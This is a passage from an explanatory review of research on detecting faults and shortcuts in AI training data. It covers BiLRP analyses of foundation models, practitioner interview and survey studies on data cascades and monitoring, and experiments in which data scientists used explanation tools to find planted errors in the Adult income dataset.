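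To find the reason, the researchers examined the foundation model by itself. They used BiLRP, a method related to the one that exposed the copyright tags on horse pictures. BiLRP takes two images that a model treats as similar and divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. For two X-rays of patients with COVID-19, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. The method needed no information about the images' sources and did not depend on the detector's later diagnosis.

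CLIP, the network that Domino uses for photographs, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every picture lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, judged similarity by the truck itself. On pictures of fish, however, all three models responded to the people holding the fish and not to the fish.

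Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method is more to blame than the data. Printed text greatly helps CLIP match images to captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the two causes, because CLIP was also trained on different images from the other two models.

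Their experiment with factory inspection gives better evidence. A simple detector looked for faulty products by comparing each new picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of good ones. It relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, which removed some of that detail, the share of faulty products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. With the same training data, changing the formula for the distance between pictures made the detector more or less vulnerable, so the method mattered. The data also mattered, because training pictures shrunk in both ways would have shown that the fine detail was unreliable.

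Inherited shortcuts make failures harder to trace. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns in a statement that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to all the specialised models built on it. The developer of the COVID-19 detector could have inspected all 3,132 X-rays and noticed the printed text, but the images would not have shown why the detector gave it so much weight. The reason lay partly in a model that somebody else had trained, on images the developer might never see.

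## Interviews, surveys and observation of practitioners

In most of the experiments described so far, developers tested their own methods. Researchers have also interviewed, surveyed and watched practitioners who build machine-learning systems. Practitioners often discover data faults late or by accident, and explanation tools have helped them less than one might expect.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, assessing loans and protecting wildlife. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers studied "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes harmful effects that compound at later stages of a project. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced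 at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moved a traffic camera, and the system stopped detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Patrollers disputed a model's predictions about poaching, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from its data |
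| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format |

In one case, developers used clean images to train models that detect eye disease, aiming for high accuracy, but in real use the models failed when an image had small specks of dust on it. A held-out test on equally clean images could not have revealed this. Sambasivan and colleagues mention the case only briefly and give no error rates, but other practitioners described similar problems. One said that a drop of oil or water can blur part of an image, and a model may then mistake the blurred part for cancer. A few developers deliberately added noisy images to their training data, which made the data look worse but the model more reliable.

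The practitioners had no good way to measure the quality of a dataset directly, so they judged it by the accuracy of the whole system. Many also assumed that their data were representative and consulted subject experts only after the model had failed. Cascades that began with changes in the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after release.

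Incentives added to the delay. Practitioners described work on data as slow and poorly rewarded, while new models led to publications and jobs. Their courses had used clean, ready-made datasets, but 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch. The people who collected the data often had little reason to be careful. A community health worker in India stopped making the effort after noticing that the pay was the same for good and bad records.

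Conflicting incentives affected eight of the 14 practitioners in Africa but only two of the 16 in the United States. The American teams could more often use existing sources such as satellite images, while the African and Indian teams mostly depended on local partners to collect data. This may explain the difference, although the groups are small.

The 92% figure doesn't mean that 92% of AI systems have faulty training data, because a cascade could be anything from wasted work to harm to patients, and many had causes other than unrepresentative data. The practitioners also gave their own accounts of what had gone wrong, and the pandemic prevented the researchers from watching them work. Practitioners couldn't report faults they hadn't discovered, so the interviews may understate how common such problems are.

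### How teams trace a fault

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online shops, to talk through real incidents. The teams in five of the seven group sessions had no overall map of how data moved through their systems, so they traced faults backwards by hand. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting at the point where data entered the system.

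One team took a few months to discover that one of its filters had been removing a quarter of the data. A filter like this can make a representative dataset unrepresentative without anyone deciding to leave a group out. Another team found a similar fault quickly because it had an automatically generated map of its data, which showed where the number of examples fell. Such a map is a useful safeguard that takes little effort, but it can't show which examples were never collected.

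Some teams relied on other people to notice problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. This works only for outputs that colleagues see and know enough to question. If a system fails mainly for customers in a distant region, staff at head office may never notice.

Acting on a model's predictions can also distort the data that developers use to check it. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model rates as high-risk, fewer of them return, and the model's predictions look wrong. Teams in two sessions dealt with this by not acting on the predictions for a small group. The same approach would have exposed the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, but withholding intensive care from asthmatic patients would have been unacceptable. Teams in two other sessions ruled out such tests because of regulations or the risk of losses.

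Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 23% did not monitor their systems after release. About 40% took from three days to more than a week to find and fix a problem. That seems much faster than the two to three years reported in the earlier interviews, but the survey covered every kind of problem, including slow responses and crashes, and only those that somebody had noticed. Some of the 11% of respondents who neither monitored their systems nor reported any problems may have had failures without knowing it.

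The respondents blamed poor performance partly on differences between training data and real use, and unfair results partly on imbalanced training data. Naveed and colleagues did not check these suspicions against any particular failure.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, describe a researcher who found that a model for identifying names did especially badly on names that seemed to come from one ethnic group. The researcher found datasets with many such names and retrained the model, but did not report how much this helped. The fault was unusually easy to describe because anyone reading a list of the errors could see what the names had in common.

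That study is preliminary and includes only four interviews, all with academic researchers whom Zohra and Johnson chose partly for their detailed answers about debugging. The interviewees are probably better at debugging than most people. Even so, Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often don't do enough to help people understand what causes unexpected behaviour.

### Synthetic data and labels made by models

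Developers now often use AI models to produce training data and to check it. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026). Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical systems.

One engineer's team had too many labelled driving recordings to check by hand, so it trained a first model on the labels and ran it on all the data. If the loss on a recording was unusually high, the team suspected a wrong label and reworked it before the next round of training. This method finds many more errors than manual checking could, but it can miss mistakes that annotators make consistently. If they always overlook faded lane markings, for example, the model learns to do the same, so its predictions match the wrong labels and the loss stays low. A correct label on a rare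 situation may also produce a high loss, so a careless reviewer could remove the examples most needed for training.

Another participant warned about synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples. Examples generated from a few real samples all resemble those samples and may not cover the boundary between one class and another. If a hospital turned X-rays from five patients with a rare fracture into 5,000 images, an auditor who only counted images would wrongly conclude that the fracture was no longer underrepresented.

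Other participants found synthetic data valuable. One trusted distances in simulated scenes more than outdoor measurements, because the exact position of every simulated object is known. Another used artificial scenarios for events too rare to record. These experiences are compatible with the warning, since a simulation can fill a gap in the data if its designers know which situation is missing and can reproduce it accurately.

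A participant who analyses car crashes gave the clearest example of missing data. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so they never enter the dataset. The participant estimated that the missing 10% of crashes included 95% of the fatal ones.

Participants also found it hard to trace a car's mistake when a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Engineers can check what separate programs for seeing, planning and control pass to one another, but with a single network they have to experiment to find the cause. Different teams often looked after data sources, models and checks, and nobody followed a fault across all three.

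Gopinath and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and many of their examples come from one person. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur in current work, but do not show how common they are. The researchers did not inspect the datasets or test whether the participants' explanations were correct.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Practitioners use explanation methods to look for problems in data. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners described in *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, 58.8% had used them to understand patterns in data and 52.9% to debug models.

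In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on the Adult income data. They had first asked six other data scientists about common problems at work, then built those problems into the task. Six of the 11 used an additive model, which graphs the effect of each input. The other five used SHAP scores for an opaque model made of many decision trees.

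SHAP scores an input by averaging the effect of adding it over every order in which the inputs can be added. Suppose a model has only two inputs, age and education. If adding age first raises the predicted chance of a high income by 10 percentage points, and adding it after education raises that chance by 20, age's score is 15.

| Problem | How the researchers included it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
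| Wrongly filled ages | Changed the age to 38 for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Included education both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
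| Too few errors to draw conclusions from | Asked how to improve the model after showing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The participants did best on the questions that least required the tools. Anyone who knows that jobs and wages have changed since 1994 can doubt the old data without looking at a graph. The wrongly filled-in ages, however, caused a sharp jump in predicted income at 38, which the tools displayed. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant read the graph correctly but did not ask whether people of 38 earn so much more than people of 37 or 39. In the pneumonia project, the doctors could make that kind of check because they knew how asthma was treated.

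The test probably made the faults easier to notice than they would be at work. The researchers asked directly about the relationship between age and income, whereas an engineer with a new dataset has no such questions as a guide. They also counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. However, most participants were unfamiliar with the dataset, and people who had worked with it for months might have done better. Only five or six people used each tool, too few to show which tool was better.

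### The leaning towards deployment

Kaur and colleagues compared the tools in a larger survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. Participants who saw the additive model read their charts more accurately, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding than those who saw SHAP scores. This supports using readable models for tables of data, especially as the two models were almost equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%). But one of the researchers, Caruana, had promoted additive models since the pneumonia work, so an independent comparison would be useful.

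About half the participants saw explanatory charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important appeared to be the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants gave ratings on the favourable side of the scale.

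Many participants said they relied on intuition or on the model's performance figures, while others invented reasons for what the charts showed. This is worrying for anyone who expects explanations to stop a faulty model from reaching users. But the manipulation changed only the charts, so participants who ignored them and judged by test accuracy had the same evidence whether or not the charts were manipulated. The ratings were also hypothetical, and people might be more careful if a customer's money or health depended on the decision.

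More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. But only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe what the scores meant in explanations of individual predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. Some participants without much technical knowledge still noticed that something was wrong, including one who asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

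The problem also occurs with image classifiers. In the 200-person study of dog-breed classifiers described earlier, participants who were not warned did not reliably reject faulty models, and computer-science students often misdescribed what groups of a model's errors had in common.

### Whether a tool is better than none

Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so the study could not show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested this with 119 practitioners and a similarly altered version of the income data. A control group had a standard model with no built-in explanations. The others had an additive model, SHAP scores or an interactive dashboard made by Microsoft or Google. All participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

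| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
| Additive model | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
| SHAP | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Microsoft dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| Google dashboard | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40% on average. The groups with tools scored barely higher, but they may not have been guessing. The researchers had written some of the wrong options to look plausible to anyone who glanced at a chart, and participants often chose these.

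The control group read more documentation and wrote more of its own code. It could also open hints, some of which contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw from the start. The result therefore fits the idea that people think harder about a chart when they have had to look for it, and doesn't show that explanations are useless. Kaur and colleagues suggest that people settle for an answer that seems good enough, and that polished charts encourage them to settle sooner.

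Scores tended to be higher among participants who suspected errors in the data and lower among those who felt more confident, though both relationships were fairly weak. The questions mostly tested whether participants understood the model, not whether they could find a fault in its training data. Everyone received the same $25, so participants who found a quick answer had little reason to keep checking. An engineer who will have to repair the system later may keep checking for longer.

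### Inspecting data with AI assistants

In 2020, data scientists had to write or find the code for each check themselves, but many can now ask an AI assistant to write it. One of the four researchers whom Zohra and Johnson interviewed preferred to have ChatGPT write debugging code and then ask it for refinements. None of these studies of practitioners measured whether assistants help people find data faults.

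Some of the 2020 results are probably out of date for people who work with an assistant. An assistant that lists every job category would probably flag the three names for federal employees, and a simple count would show too many people aged 38. The UNMASK experiments, in which language models proposed suspicious patterns in text, also suggest that assistants can raise possibilities a person might overlook.

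The tendency to accept a convenient explanation may be harder to change. If a user asks why income jumps at 38, an assistant might find that some ages were filled in wrongly, or it might offer a believable explanation, such as careers peaking in middle age. The 2024 experiment did not involve assistants, but it gives some reason to worry that users would accept that explanation without checking.

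A fair test would need a new dataset, because the Adult data and its known flaws are probably covered in the assistants' training text. It should also give some participants no hint about where to look. Some of the data should lack an entire group, because an assistant can quickly count the ages in a table, but detecting a missing group requires knowing which groups the data should include.
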